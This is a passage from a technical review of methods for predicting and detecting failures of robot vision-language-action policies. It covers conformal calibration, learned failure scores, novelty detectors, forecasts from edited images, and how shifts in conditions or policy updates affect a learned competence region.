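Most conformal methods set aside some failures for calibration, but this one uses the same failures to build the region and to set its radius. With 25 failures, it can guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. For an ordinary classifier trained on 15 of those failures and calibrated on the other 10, the lowest possible guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. The researchers also tested the method on a simulated drone that uses its camera to fly through a gate. A person stopped 45 of 200 flights, and the software compared camera images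 after compressing each to 400 numbers. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed below the target. A distance measure that also accounts for the nearest safe states produced fewer false alarms.

A bound on misses still doesn't determine how often the policy succeeds when there is no alarm, which is what the user of a competence region wants to know. Suppose a warning system misses 5% of failures and gives false alarms in 20% of successful runs. If the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, 5 failures and 720 successes pass without an alarm, so 0.7% of the unflagged runs fail. If the policy fails in 500 runs, 25 failures and 400 successes pass without an alarm, so 5.9% of the unflagged runs fail. With ε = 0.05, the unflagged runs meet the requirement in the first case but not in the second.

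An engineer can freeze the warning system and run new trials until 59 have finished without an alarm. If all 59 succeeded, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that unflagged runs succeed at least 95% of the time.

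## What do a policy's internal features reveal about coming failure?

Before a VLA policy outputs a movement, its network turns the camera images and instruction into thousands of intermediate numbers. These internal features often differ between runs that will succeed and runs that will fail, and a small second network can learn to tell the two apart. The second network adds almost no delay because the policy computes the features anyway, but its scores are much less reliable on tasks missing from its training data.

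### Training a failure score

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a single failure detector for many tasks. They ran a policy, labeled each rollout only by its final outcome, and recorded the features in the network's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions. This layer produces several vectors at each step t, which they combined into one feature vector e_t.

A small network g then learns to score these vectors. The simpler of two versions scores each step separately and adds up the results:

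s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes s_t towards its maximum, t, throughout every failed run, and towards 0 throughout every successful one. Suppose the network outputs 0.2 for each of the first 50 steps, the robot drops a pot, and the output rises to 0.9 for the next 50. The total is 10 when the pot falls and 55 at the end, whereas a run that stayed at 0.2 would end at 20. The other version uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Both train in about a minute and take under a millisecond per step.

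Since the total rises even in successful runs, the alarm threshold has to rise too. Gu and colleagues set it at μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful held-out runs at step t and h_t is a margin from conformal prediction. For new runs that resemble the held-out ones, this threshold limits false alarms to a chosen share α of successful runs, but it doesn't limit missed failures.

The researchers tested three VLA policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on the ten long tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 runs per task. They trained the detector on seven tasks and kept the other three, chosen at random, as "unseen" tasks. These were new to the detector, but the policies had already trained on LIBERO. A copy of π0 also ran in another simulator, SimplerEnv, with three seen tasks and one unseen task for each of two robots. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, three of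 them unseen, and the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

Some comparison methods measured the policy's confidence in its outputs, disagreement among ten sampled actions, or changes between successive planned movements. Others measured how close the features were to those of past successes and failures. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Policy and setting | Summed score, seen tasks | Summed score, unseen tasks | LSTM, unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
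|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| π0 copy, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Averaged over the four simulated settings, the summed score reached 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best other method, which measured distances between features. The policy's confidence in its outputs predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC close to 0.5 in most tests. The detector's lead is less certain in any single setting, because results often varied by 0.05 to 0.1 depending on which tasks were unseen. The figures for seen tasks are slightly inflated because Gu and colleagues used the same runs to tune the detector.

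The drop from 0.87 to 0.64 on the real arm is the most important result for anyone deploying a robot. In simulation, plots of π0-FAST's features showed failures from different tasks clustering in one "failure zone", but no such zone appeared on the real arm. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. The alarm threshold also transferred imperfectly to unseen tasks, where successful runs set off more alarms than the chosen α allowed in three of the five settings.

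### How much can a clock predict?

LIBERO stops a run as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the step limit, so failing runs are always the longest. An alarm that goes off near the limit will therefore catch every failure without using any information about the robot.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's sets of tasks. Elapsed time alone flagged every failure, with false alarms in only 10.1% of successful runs. They then scored each run only up to the length of the shortest recorded run of the same task. With this cutoff, all runs of a task have the same elapsed time and therefore the same score, and the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.5.

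Gu and colleagues had noticed the problem and made the same cut in their LIBERO tests, so elapsed time can't explain those results. On the real arm, all runs of a task lasted equally long whatever the outcome, but this meant that recording continued after an early success. Because the AUROC used the highest score from the whole run, some of the 0.87 on seen tasks may come from recognising that the robot had already finished, which is much easier than predicting success.

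Differences in task difficulty can inflate the results in a similar way. If a policy nearly always fails at one task and succeeds at another, a detector can rank most runs correctly just by recognising the task. Jadhav and colleagues therefore compare only runs of the same task. They trained the summed-score detector themselves and, with both precautions, found an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.80 on six sets of simulated runs. These runs included changes in lighting, objects and camera position, which also made the test harder.

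In the original experiments with π0-FAST on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. It can't have been responding to a mistake, so it was probably responding to a hard task or an awkward starting arrangement. This is useful for estimating a competence region, which depends on how difficult the starting conditions are, though it would be a weakness in a detector meant to detect mistakes.

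### Finding the moment when a run goes wrong

The training method above labels every step of a failed run as failure, even if the robot did everything correctly until it dropped a cup at the end. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses only final outcomes as labels, but its network learns which steps matter.

Their training compares the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one. The loss is

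max(0, m − max s_fail + max s_success),

where m is the required gap. Suppose a failed run scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 over five steps, and a successful run peaks at 0.3. With m = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training raises the failed run's peak and lowers the successful run's. It doesn't force the early steps of the failed run to look like failures.

After some training, another loss treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure. In the example, this is the fourth step. The loss is zero if the average score from that step onwards exceeds the earlier average by a set margin. Here the averages are 0.75 and 0.13, so a margin of 0.5 is already met. In OpenVLA's failed runs, the estimated start came 42% of the way through on average, close to the 40% average when GPT-5.2 marked the start from video.

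Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. On unseen LIBERO tasks, the new method reached 83% for OpenVLA and 89% for π0, against 78% and 80% for the summed score. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it reached 71% for the newer policy π0.5, seven points above the summed score, but a simple measure of distance between features reached 70%. With a real xArm 6 robot, the new method reached 91% and 97% on unseen tasks in two task sets, against 80% and 88% for the summed score. The summed score did better on the seen tasks of one set, with 99% against 97%.

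Elapsed time may account for some of this accuracy on LIBERO, because an alarm counts at any point in a run and runs are not cut to the length of the shortest one. To set the threshold, Park and colleagues extend short successful runs by repeating their last score. A score that only rises with time would level off in these extended runs but keep rising in failing ones, so it would eventually cross the threshold. But on average the alarms came slightly before the marked start of the failure. Alarms based only on elapsed time would probably come later, since the score would not cross the threshold until most successful runs had finished.

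The score can also help prevent failures. When π0 generated several actions at each decision and the robot took the one with the lowest failure score, success on held-out LIBERO runs rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Predicting the failure and naming it

A detector can score well by recognising failures that have already happened, since a cup on the floor is easy to spot. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by marking a failure time in every failed run. This is the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone should step in. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the steps before that moment and discarded the rest. In testing, an alarm counts as early only if it comes no later than the failure time, which also makes it hard for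 a detector that uses only elapsed time to score well.

The detector takes its input from one layer of the vision-language network inside π0.5 or GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. At each step it separately averages the features for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM summarises the vectors so far, and two small networks take this summary as input. One outputs the failure score, the other probabilities for ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or no progress. A third network, used to aid training, matches the summary to a written description of the current action.

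The experiments covered 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG improved the main measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Its top three predictions included the correct type of failure up to 44% more often than those of a baseline that relied on how common each type was. Knowing the type is more useful than only knowing that a failure is coming, because a robot can retry a failed grasp but may need a person if it has stalled. Training VLA-TuG also takes more work, because someone has to watch every failed run and record when and how it went wrong.

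Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that, with a stated confidence, both limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum share of early detections. When test tasks matched the calibration tasks, both targets held every time the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for the alternatives. The guarantee was less reliable on unseen tasks, where the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. (The abstract also applies the 86% to missed failures, but the more detailed statement in the introduction covers only false alarms.)

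### Predicting what an action will do

The methods described so far judge a run by what the policy has already computed. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts what the next movement will lead to. It doesn't use the policy's internal features, so its results also help show how much those features matter.

ReAP first trains a detector to turn camera images into a short vector and a risk score. It then freezes the detector and trains a predictor to estimate, from the current images and the proposed action, what the vector will be up to ten control steps later. The detector scores this predicted vector as if it came from real images, giving a risk score for the action before the robot moves. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current risk or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

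The main measure gives more credit to earlier alarms. A failure caught 30% of the way through a run scores 0.7, and a missed failure scores 0. The overall score is the average of two numbers, the mean score across failures and the share of successes that had no alarm. A system that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

| Policy and simulated tasks | ReAP | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.70 | 0.62 |
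| π0, LIBERO | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On three real-world tasks for two-armed robots, with 40 test runs each, ReAP did best on plate stacking and cube picking, but the summed score of internal features did slightly better on cloth folding.

Information about the action helps. When Liu and colleagues retrained the predictor with every action set to zero, its score with OpenVLA dropped from 0.68 to 0.52, barely better than never raising an alarm. When they instead gave the trained predictor an action from another run of the same task, the score dropped to 0.62. But the error in the predicted vector rose by only about 7%, so most of that vector can be predicted without knowing the exact action.

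The comparison with internal features is less clear than it looks in the table. In a failed run, ReAP's target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so the detector partly learns how much time has passed. Liu and colleagues trained the summed-score detector with the same rising target, although its designers had used a constant label. With the constant label, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA was 80%, higher than ReAP's 77%, but its alarms came so late that its time-weighted score was only 0.50.

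ReAP's results also depend on thresholds that vary with the fraction of the run completed. A robot can't know this fraction in advance if successful runs stop early. When the thresholds varied with the number of steps taken instead, the image detector's score on OpenVLA fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

On unseen LIBERO tasks, ReAP scored 0.57 and the best alternative 0.56, so neither images nor internal features gave much early warning. One advantage of images is that the same detector works with other policies. After training on OpenVLA's runs, it scored 0.75 on π0's, close to the 0.78 it reached when trained on π0 itself. A dropped object looks much the same whichever policy dropped it, so this result doesn't mean that the two policies have similar competence regions.

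### From a failure score to a success probability

A competence region is defined by the success probability p(x), but few of these scores can be read as probabilities. For example, the LSTM version of *SAFE* gives failed and successful runs equal total weight in training. If 15% of the training runs fail, a perfectly trained network would output 0.5 where the true risk of failure is about 15%.

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct approach. A value function predicts the total reward that a policy will collect from the current moment onwards. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the expected total is the probability of success. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, write this as

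r_t = E[S | H_t] = P(S = 1 | H_t),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and H_t is everything observed up to step t. They prove that

E[r_{t+1} | H_t] = r_t.

The best current estimate of a robot's chance of success equals the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a robot reaching for a cup gets a firm grip half the time and a weak grip otherwise, and succeeds 90% of the time with a firm grip and 30% with a weak one. Before the grasp, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.

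The equation lets a network learn from its own predictions for later steps, which is called bootstrapping. At the last step of a run, the training target is the actual outcome. At every earlier step, it is the prediction for the next step, taken from a slowly updated copy of the network. Information about outcomes gradually spreads backwards, so nobody has to label the steps in between. Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and an ideal fit, this procedure gives the true success probability at every step.

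Training every step directly on the final outcome would ideally give the same result, but bootstrapping can make better use of limited data. Suppose only two recorded runs begin from a certain cup position, and both produce a weak grip but succeed by luck. With direct training, the position would appear perfectly safe. Bootstrapping would put the chance of success near 30%, because it uses the many other runs in which a weak grip usually led to failure. However, it also spreads errors in later predictions back to earlier steps.

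A correct success probability makes alarms easy to interpret. If the robot raises an alarm when the chance of failure first reaches 50%, at least half of the runs with alarms will fail. If only 5% of all runs fail, at most 10% of all runs can set off the alarm. An engineer can check both limits on new runs, and a score that violates either one is not a correct probability.

Wu and colleagues trained a network that reads recent camera images and the instruction instead of the policy's features, although the equations hold for either input. The network learned from a policy's successes and failures, but some failed runs were given a final target other than 0, so its outputs may not be exact probabilities. Using the network to provide rewards for further training improved success rates on LIBERO by 5.4% to 13.8%. This shows that the predictions can guide learning, but their calibration needs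 a separate test. The probability of success depends on the policy, so Wu and colleagues updated the network with new runs as the policy improved.

π*0.6 is a VLA policy that improves by reinforcement learning on data from deployment. Jadhav and colleagues describe its value function as a failure predictor that learns from new outcomes between rounds of training. A Q-function is a value function that also takes the next action as an input. For tasks that need several skills in a row, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) found that multiplying the skills' Q-functions approximates the chance of completing the whole sequence.

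### From features back to conditions

An engineer can run the policy under any lighting and check which side of the alarm threshold its features fall on. It is much harder to start from the threshold and list the lamps, tables and camera positions that the policy can handle, because the threshold is a surface in a space of thousands of unlabeled features, and no general method translates it into physical conditions.

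The connection is closest at the start of a run. If x is the starting condition, the ideal prediction from the first image and instruction equals p(x) averaged over everything the image and instruction don't show. Suppose a robot can lift an empty opaque bottle but not a full one. The two bottles look identical, so they produce the same features and get the same score. The score can change once the gripper begins to slip, which may be soon enough to stop the run but is too late to help a person decide which bottles to give the robot.

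Later in a run, the features mostly reflect symptoms. When π0-FAST failed in simulation, its arm often moved into strange positions outside the camera's view, and OpenVLA often froze or trembled in place. Many conditions, such as a moved camera or an unfamiliar object, could cause either problem, so a high score doesn't identify the cause. The labels from Podolinsky and colleagues also describe symptoms. An engineer who sees "failed grasp" could check the gripper, the object and the camera, but couldn't tell from the label which of them to fix.

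A feature-based score could still help an engineer choose where to run trials. The engineer could dim the lamps in small steps, record the score at the start of each run, and look for a sudden rise. Trials on both sides of the rise would then show whether the policy fails in dimmer light or the score rose only because the image was unusual. But the engineer has to think of dimming the lamps first, because the score doesn't show which conditions to vary.

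## Does learning from failures beat detecting unfamiliar inputs?

Learning from failures usually beats detecting unfamiliar inputs once enough failures are available. In most direct comparisons, predictors trained on successes and failures outperform novelty scores, even on tasks the predictors weren't trained on. A new policy has few recorded failures, but detectors built only from successful runs can still catch many of its mistakes.

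Outcome labels matter most when a failure looks normal. If a person asks for the red cup and the robot hands over the blue one, the images and movements may all look normal. A predictor also learns from labels to ignore harmless changes, such as new lighting, under which ABot-M0 still succeeded in 95% of runs.

The case for novelty detection is that failures are scarce and varied. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy for putting a square nut on a peg. The policy sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted in one of several ways. A predictor trained only on dropped nuts might not recognise a tilted nut as a failure, whereas a novelty detector may flag anything that looks different from a success.

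Learning from failures and detecting unfamiliar inputs overlap. Many novelty detectors for robots learn from successful runs, which someone has to identify. A dropped nut counts as unfamiliar even on a familiar table, because no successful run contains one. These detectors can therefore catch failures in ordinary scenes, though sometimes only after the mistake is visible.

### Detectors built from successful runs

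Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, reduces each observation to one score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful runs. They compared nine scores. The most consistent, logpZO, uses flow matching, a method for training a network to turn data into random noise or noise into data. The software draws a straight line from each familiar observation o to a random noise vector, and the network f learns to predict the line's direction from points along it. For a new observation, the software takes one full step in the predicted direction:

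z = o + f(o, 0), score = ‖z‖²,

where the 0 marks the start of the line. The noise is centred on zero, so a familiar observation should land near zero and get a low score. For an unfamiliar one, the predicted direction is more likely to be wrong, and z tends to land farther out.

The tests covered four simulated tasks and two real tasks for a two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. In some simulated runs, the camera jumped up by 10 cm partway through. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when the best score was used in each setting. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will work best. Xu and colleagues found that logpZO ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 real ones.

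The real-robot tests also showed the main weakness of novelty detection, which is that it can flag unfamiliar conditions that the policy can handle. The researchers crumpled the towel and laid a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. But with thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a green towel. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures, though success criteria written in advance should settle that.

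Römer and colleagues reduce false alarms by also checking whether the policy seems uncertain. Their system, FIPER, samples many action sequences from the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of standard deviation because there may be several good ways to act. Suppose five sampled movements pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and five pass 10 cm to its right. Their standard deviation is 10 cm. If the ten were spread evenly between those extremes, some would hit the obstacle, yet the standard deviation would fall to about 6 cm. Entropy, computed with ten bins each 2 cm wide, correctly rises from ln 2 = 0.69 to ln 10 = 2.30.

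FIPER sums the novelty and entropy scores over short recent windows and raises an alarm only if both totals are high. On three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone, 67% for novelty alone and 69% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same tasks. That choice requires labelled failures, so a user without any might get lower accuracy.

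They also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. The table converts their results into miss rates and false-alarm rates.

| Threshold | Alarm if both scores are high | Alarm if either score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% missed, 13% false alarms | 7% missed, 57% false alarms |
| Varies over time, calibrated on whole runs | 28% missed, 16% false alarms | 2% missed, 82% false alarms |
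| Varies over time, calibrated step by step | 9% missed, 35% false alarms | 0% missed, 95% false alarms |

FIPER's 78% comes from the last row. Calibrating step by step gives no limit on false alarms over a whole run.

Sampling many actions is slow for large VLA policies, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares plans that the policy makes anyway. A VLA policy usually plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. If the rest of the old plan moves the hand left and the new plan moves it right, the policy may be failing. The first score is the disagreement between the plans divided by the speed of the planned movement, since a 2 cm difference matters more when inserting a plug than when reaching across a table. The second score measures how far the policy's last-layer features lie from their average in the training data, relative to their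 usual variation. The two scores add only 1% to 2% to the policy's computing time.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is high, because the two tend to catch different failures. Jerky movements make successive plans differ. A robot that repeats the same failed grasp may plan consistently, but its features can still look unusual.

The researchers tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. Averaged over the tasks, plan disagreement alone scored about 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.83 with π0.5. The feature score alone got 0.91 and 0.72 respectively, and the combination got 0.94 and 0.77. Combining the two didn't improve the average score over plan disagreement alone, although with X-VLA it tended to give earlier alarms.

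In both the FIPER and VLA-FAIL tests, the policy's planned actions were a better sign of failure than unfamiliar inputs. But some failures are missed by both signals, and Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### Head-to-head tests

The researchers behind *SAFE* and Park and colleagues compared outcome-trained predictors with novelty scores on the same runs. In both cases, however, they extended the novelty scores to use failures as well. The distance scores in *SAFE*, for example, took the form

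s = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures),

where e is the current feature vector and d is its distance from a set of recorded ones. For logpZO, the researchers trained one network on successes and another on failures, and subtracted the second score from the first. This gives every method the same data, but it compares two ways of learning from failures and doesn't show how well the original novelty detectors would have done.

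Park and colleagues also tested scores that measure disagreement among ten actions sampled at each step. These scores need no failure data. The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks new to the detector. The last two columns give the best result among the five novelty scores and the best among the four action-sampling scores.

| Policy and tasks | Park and colleagues' outcome-trained predictor | Best novelty score, extended with failures | Best action-sampling score |
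|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 83% | 64% | 67% |
| π0, LIBERO | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71% | 70% | 59% |
| π0.5, real cube tasks | 91% | 68% | Not tested |
| π0.5, real kitchen tasks | 97% | 84% | Not tested |

The last two columns have an advantage because they show the best of several methods, picked after seeing the results. The outcome-trained predictor still led in every row, and the result was close only on VLABench.

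New tasks are hard for novelty scores because they look unfamiliar whether or not the robot is doing them well. With OpenVLA, a feature distance similar to the one in VLA-FAIL scored 67% on seen tasks but 51% on unseen ones, while Park and colleagues' predictor dropped only from 85% to 83%. On the real arm in *SAFE*, the outcome-trained score's AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones, while the novelty score logpZO fell from 0.64 to 0.52, close to guessing.

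Novelty scores performed better in some comparisons. On kitchen tasks that the detectors had seen in training, the extended logpZO reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, against 78% for the summed score from *SAFE*, though Park and colleagues' own predictor reached 97%. With π0 on seen LIBERO tasks, a feature distance was less accurate than their predictor but gave earlier alarms, so it scored slightly better on a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alarms. A novelty score also performed best on one of five test suites in Jadhav and colleagues' 2026 streaming study.

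These percentages are not directly comparable with those for FAIL-Detect and FIPER, which monitored policies trained for a single task. In that setting the detector never encounters a new task, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to indicate a failure.

### Forecasting failures from edited images

Novelty scores can also help before the robot moves. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used them to forecast how changes in the surroundings would affect two policies that pick up objects. Both were diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The two policies succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions.

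The forecast starts with camera images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image-editing model changes one thing in each, for example by adding a person beside the table, and a vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request. The software then measures how far the policy's features for each edited image lie from those for the most similar ordinary images, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it flags about 35% of unedited images, matching the policies' normal failure rate. The forecast is simply

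predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

If the software flags 60 of 100 images with blue lighting, it forecasts a 40% success rate under that lighting. The forecast can be accurate even if the software flags the wrong images, as long as the share it flags is close to the robot's actual failure rate.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts in more than 500 real trials. They varied the colours of the lighting and table background, added objects or a person, and changed the table height. Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would do much more harm than the person. An engineer could easily have guessed the opposite, because the training data already included many object positions.

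Across the twelve changes, the rank correlation between forecast and measured success was 0.8 (1 is a perfect ranking) for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per change. That is fair for the first policy, but chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so it doesn't explain most of the second policy's error.

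Forecasts from real images of the changed scenes had average errors of 20 and 21 points, no better than forecasts from edited images, so unrealistic edits may not explain the errors. The forecasts from real images were noisier, though, because they used only about 20 images per change, against 100 edited ones. Still, the results suggest that an unusual image is an imperfect sign of failure even when the image is real. The method also can't predict the effect of anything the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object.

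These errors are too large for the forecasts to locate the boundary of a competence region, but the forecasts can help decide which changes to test first. The researchers also used them to choose new training data. They collected about 100 demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts and retrained the first policy. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven under those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new data. They didn't test adding the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much the forecasts contributed.

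### Using both signals

Outcome-trained predictors are the better choice when engineers have recorded successes and failures on tasks similar to those the robot will face. Novelty and action-based scores are more useful for a new policy with few recorded failures, or for ranking untested changes.

A robot can also run both kinds of detector and raise an alarm either when one of them does or only when both do. Suppose an outcome-trained predictor misses 20% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs, while a novelty detector has a rate of 30% for each. If their errors are independent, accepting an alarm from either detector cuts misses to 6% but increases false alarms to 37%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 3% but increases misses to 44%. Their errors would probably overlap, which would make both the gains and the losses smaller. Requiring agreement is reasonable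 when the robot's mistakes are easy to fix, but if the robot could hurt someone, an alarm from either detector should be enough.

Neither rule can replace trials for drawing a competence region. Xu and colleagues tested two spill-cleaning policies with a green towel that was equally new to both, but one succeeded in 76% of 50 runs and the other in 52%. Going by those rates, with ε = 0.3, the towel belongs in the first policy's region but not the second's.

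## What happens to a learned region when conditions or the policy change?

A learned region describes one policy under the conditions of its trials. Later, the robot may meet a different mix of conditions, its parts may wear or move, and engineers may retrain the policy. Each of these changes makes different estimates inaccurate, and engineers can correct only some of those estimates without new trials.

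### A different mix of conditions

Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds with 99% of boxes and 91% of bags, so both belong to its competence region at ε = 0.1. If 90% of the items are boxes, its overall success rate is 98.2%. If the warehouse switches to 90% bags, the rate drops to 91.8%. The region is still correct, but a certificate that the robot succeeds at least 95% of the time is now wrong. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, calls this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't.

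An engineer who knows p(x) for boxes and bags can calculate the new average without running more trials. Alarm thresholds are harder to correct, because conformal prediction assumes that new failures resemble the ones used to set the threshold. For example, if a threshold misses 2% of failures in which the robot drops something and 20% of those in which it stalls, its overall miss rate is 3.8% when nine in ten failures are drops and 18.2% when nine in ten are stalls.

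### A worn gripper or a moved camera

A worn gripper can lower p(x) itself, which the survey calls real concept drift. The region's boundary then moves, and every estimate from the old trials becomes doubtful. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Engineers need new outcomes to locate the new boundary.

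Whether a change in conditions moves the robot to a different x or changes p(x) depends partly on which factors x includes. If x includes camera position, a bumped camera moves the robot to another value of x, which the old trials may already cover. Otherwise the bump changes p(x), as a change in any other omitted factor can. Including more factors therefore keeps a learned region valid for longer, but requires more trials.

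Jadhav and colleagues measured how changed conditions affect SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, on simulated kitchen tasks. The policy failed in 12% of runs under normal conditions, 37% after they moved the camera by 5 cm and 5 degrees, and 38% after they cut the friction of the gripper's fingers to 3% of normal. They chose the strength of each change to bring the failure rate near 40%, so these figures don't show how much typical wear would raise it. A novelty check on the starting image would miss the loss of friction, because no camera image shows it.

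Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. In another set of tasks, dim light raised the failure rate from 17% to 42%, and recoloured objects raised it to 39%. If the two effects were independent, both together would give a failure rate of about 57%, but the measured rate was 77%. A region estimated by varying one factor at a time could therefore include combinations in which the policy usually fails.

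Slow wear is hard to notice. Suppose an engineer investigates whenever 100 runs include at least 10 failures. If the success rate has dropped from 95% to 90%, this rule catches the drop only 55% of the time. Sudden changes are easier to spot, but they can happen during a run, and a region defined only over starting conditions can't account for the failures they cause. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared simulated runs with and without a controlled change partway through. Across fourteen policies, between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that succeeded without the change failed with it.

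### A new version of the policy

Since a competence region belongs to one policy, retraining can move its boundary. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines failure risk as the chance that a run fails if the robot takes a proposed action and then continues with a particular version of the policy. After an update, it treats the risk scores as provisional until they are refreshed with outcomes from the new version. An update can also make detectors that read the policy's internal features less reliable, because the new version may compute different features from the same image.

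Updates can also make a policy worse. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that retrains a VLA policy on skills the robot performed successfully, then tests each new version before adopting it. On ten simulated tasks, the system rejected 5 of 12 new versions. On one real task, where the system had advised against retraining, the researchers retrained anyway and success fell from 40% to 20%, but with 20 tests of each version, that drop could be due to chance.

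Retraining can also damage some tasks much more than others. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, continued training SmolVLA by trial and error on seven simulated tasks. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting value. With a fixed amount of random exploration, three training runs ended with four, one and no collapsed tasks. In the run with one collapsed task, the average success rate fell from 65% to 47%. That drop revealed a problem, but not that one task had declined far more than the others. A method that adjusted the exploration prevented collapses in all three of its runs, though it didn't improve on the original policy.

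Zhang and colleagues' system stores notes on when to avoid the policy. After testing a new version, it keeps these notes but marks them as unverified for the current policy. Engineers could likewise treat an old competence map as unverified and use it to decide where to test first.

### Preparing a detector for change

A failure detector trained under one kind of change may not work under another. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple detector on OpenVLA's features while something blocked part of the camera's view. Within failed runs, it distinguished the steps just before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.97. When the camera shook instead, the AUROC was 0.69. The detector also gave an average of more than three separate warnings per run in unaltered scenes.

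In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for several changes. They started from *SAFE*, the feature-based detector, and ran the policies again with extra objects in view or reworded instructions. They added these runs to the detector's training data and to the runs that set its threshold.

The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus. The real tests used a Franka arm in the standard DROID setup, with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting poses. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

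| Policy and setting | ROC-AUC, *SAFE* | ROC-AUC, *SAFECAST* | F1, *SAFE* | F1, *SAFECAST* | F1, always predicting failure |
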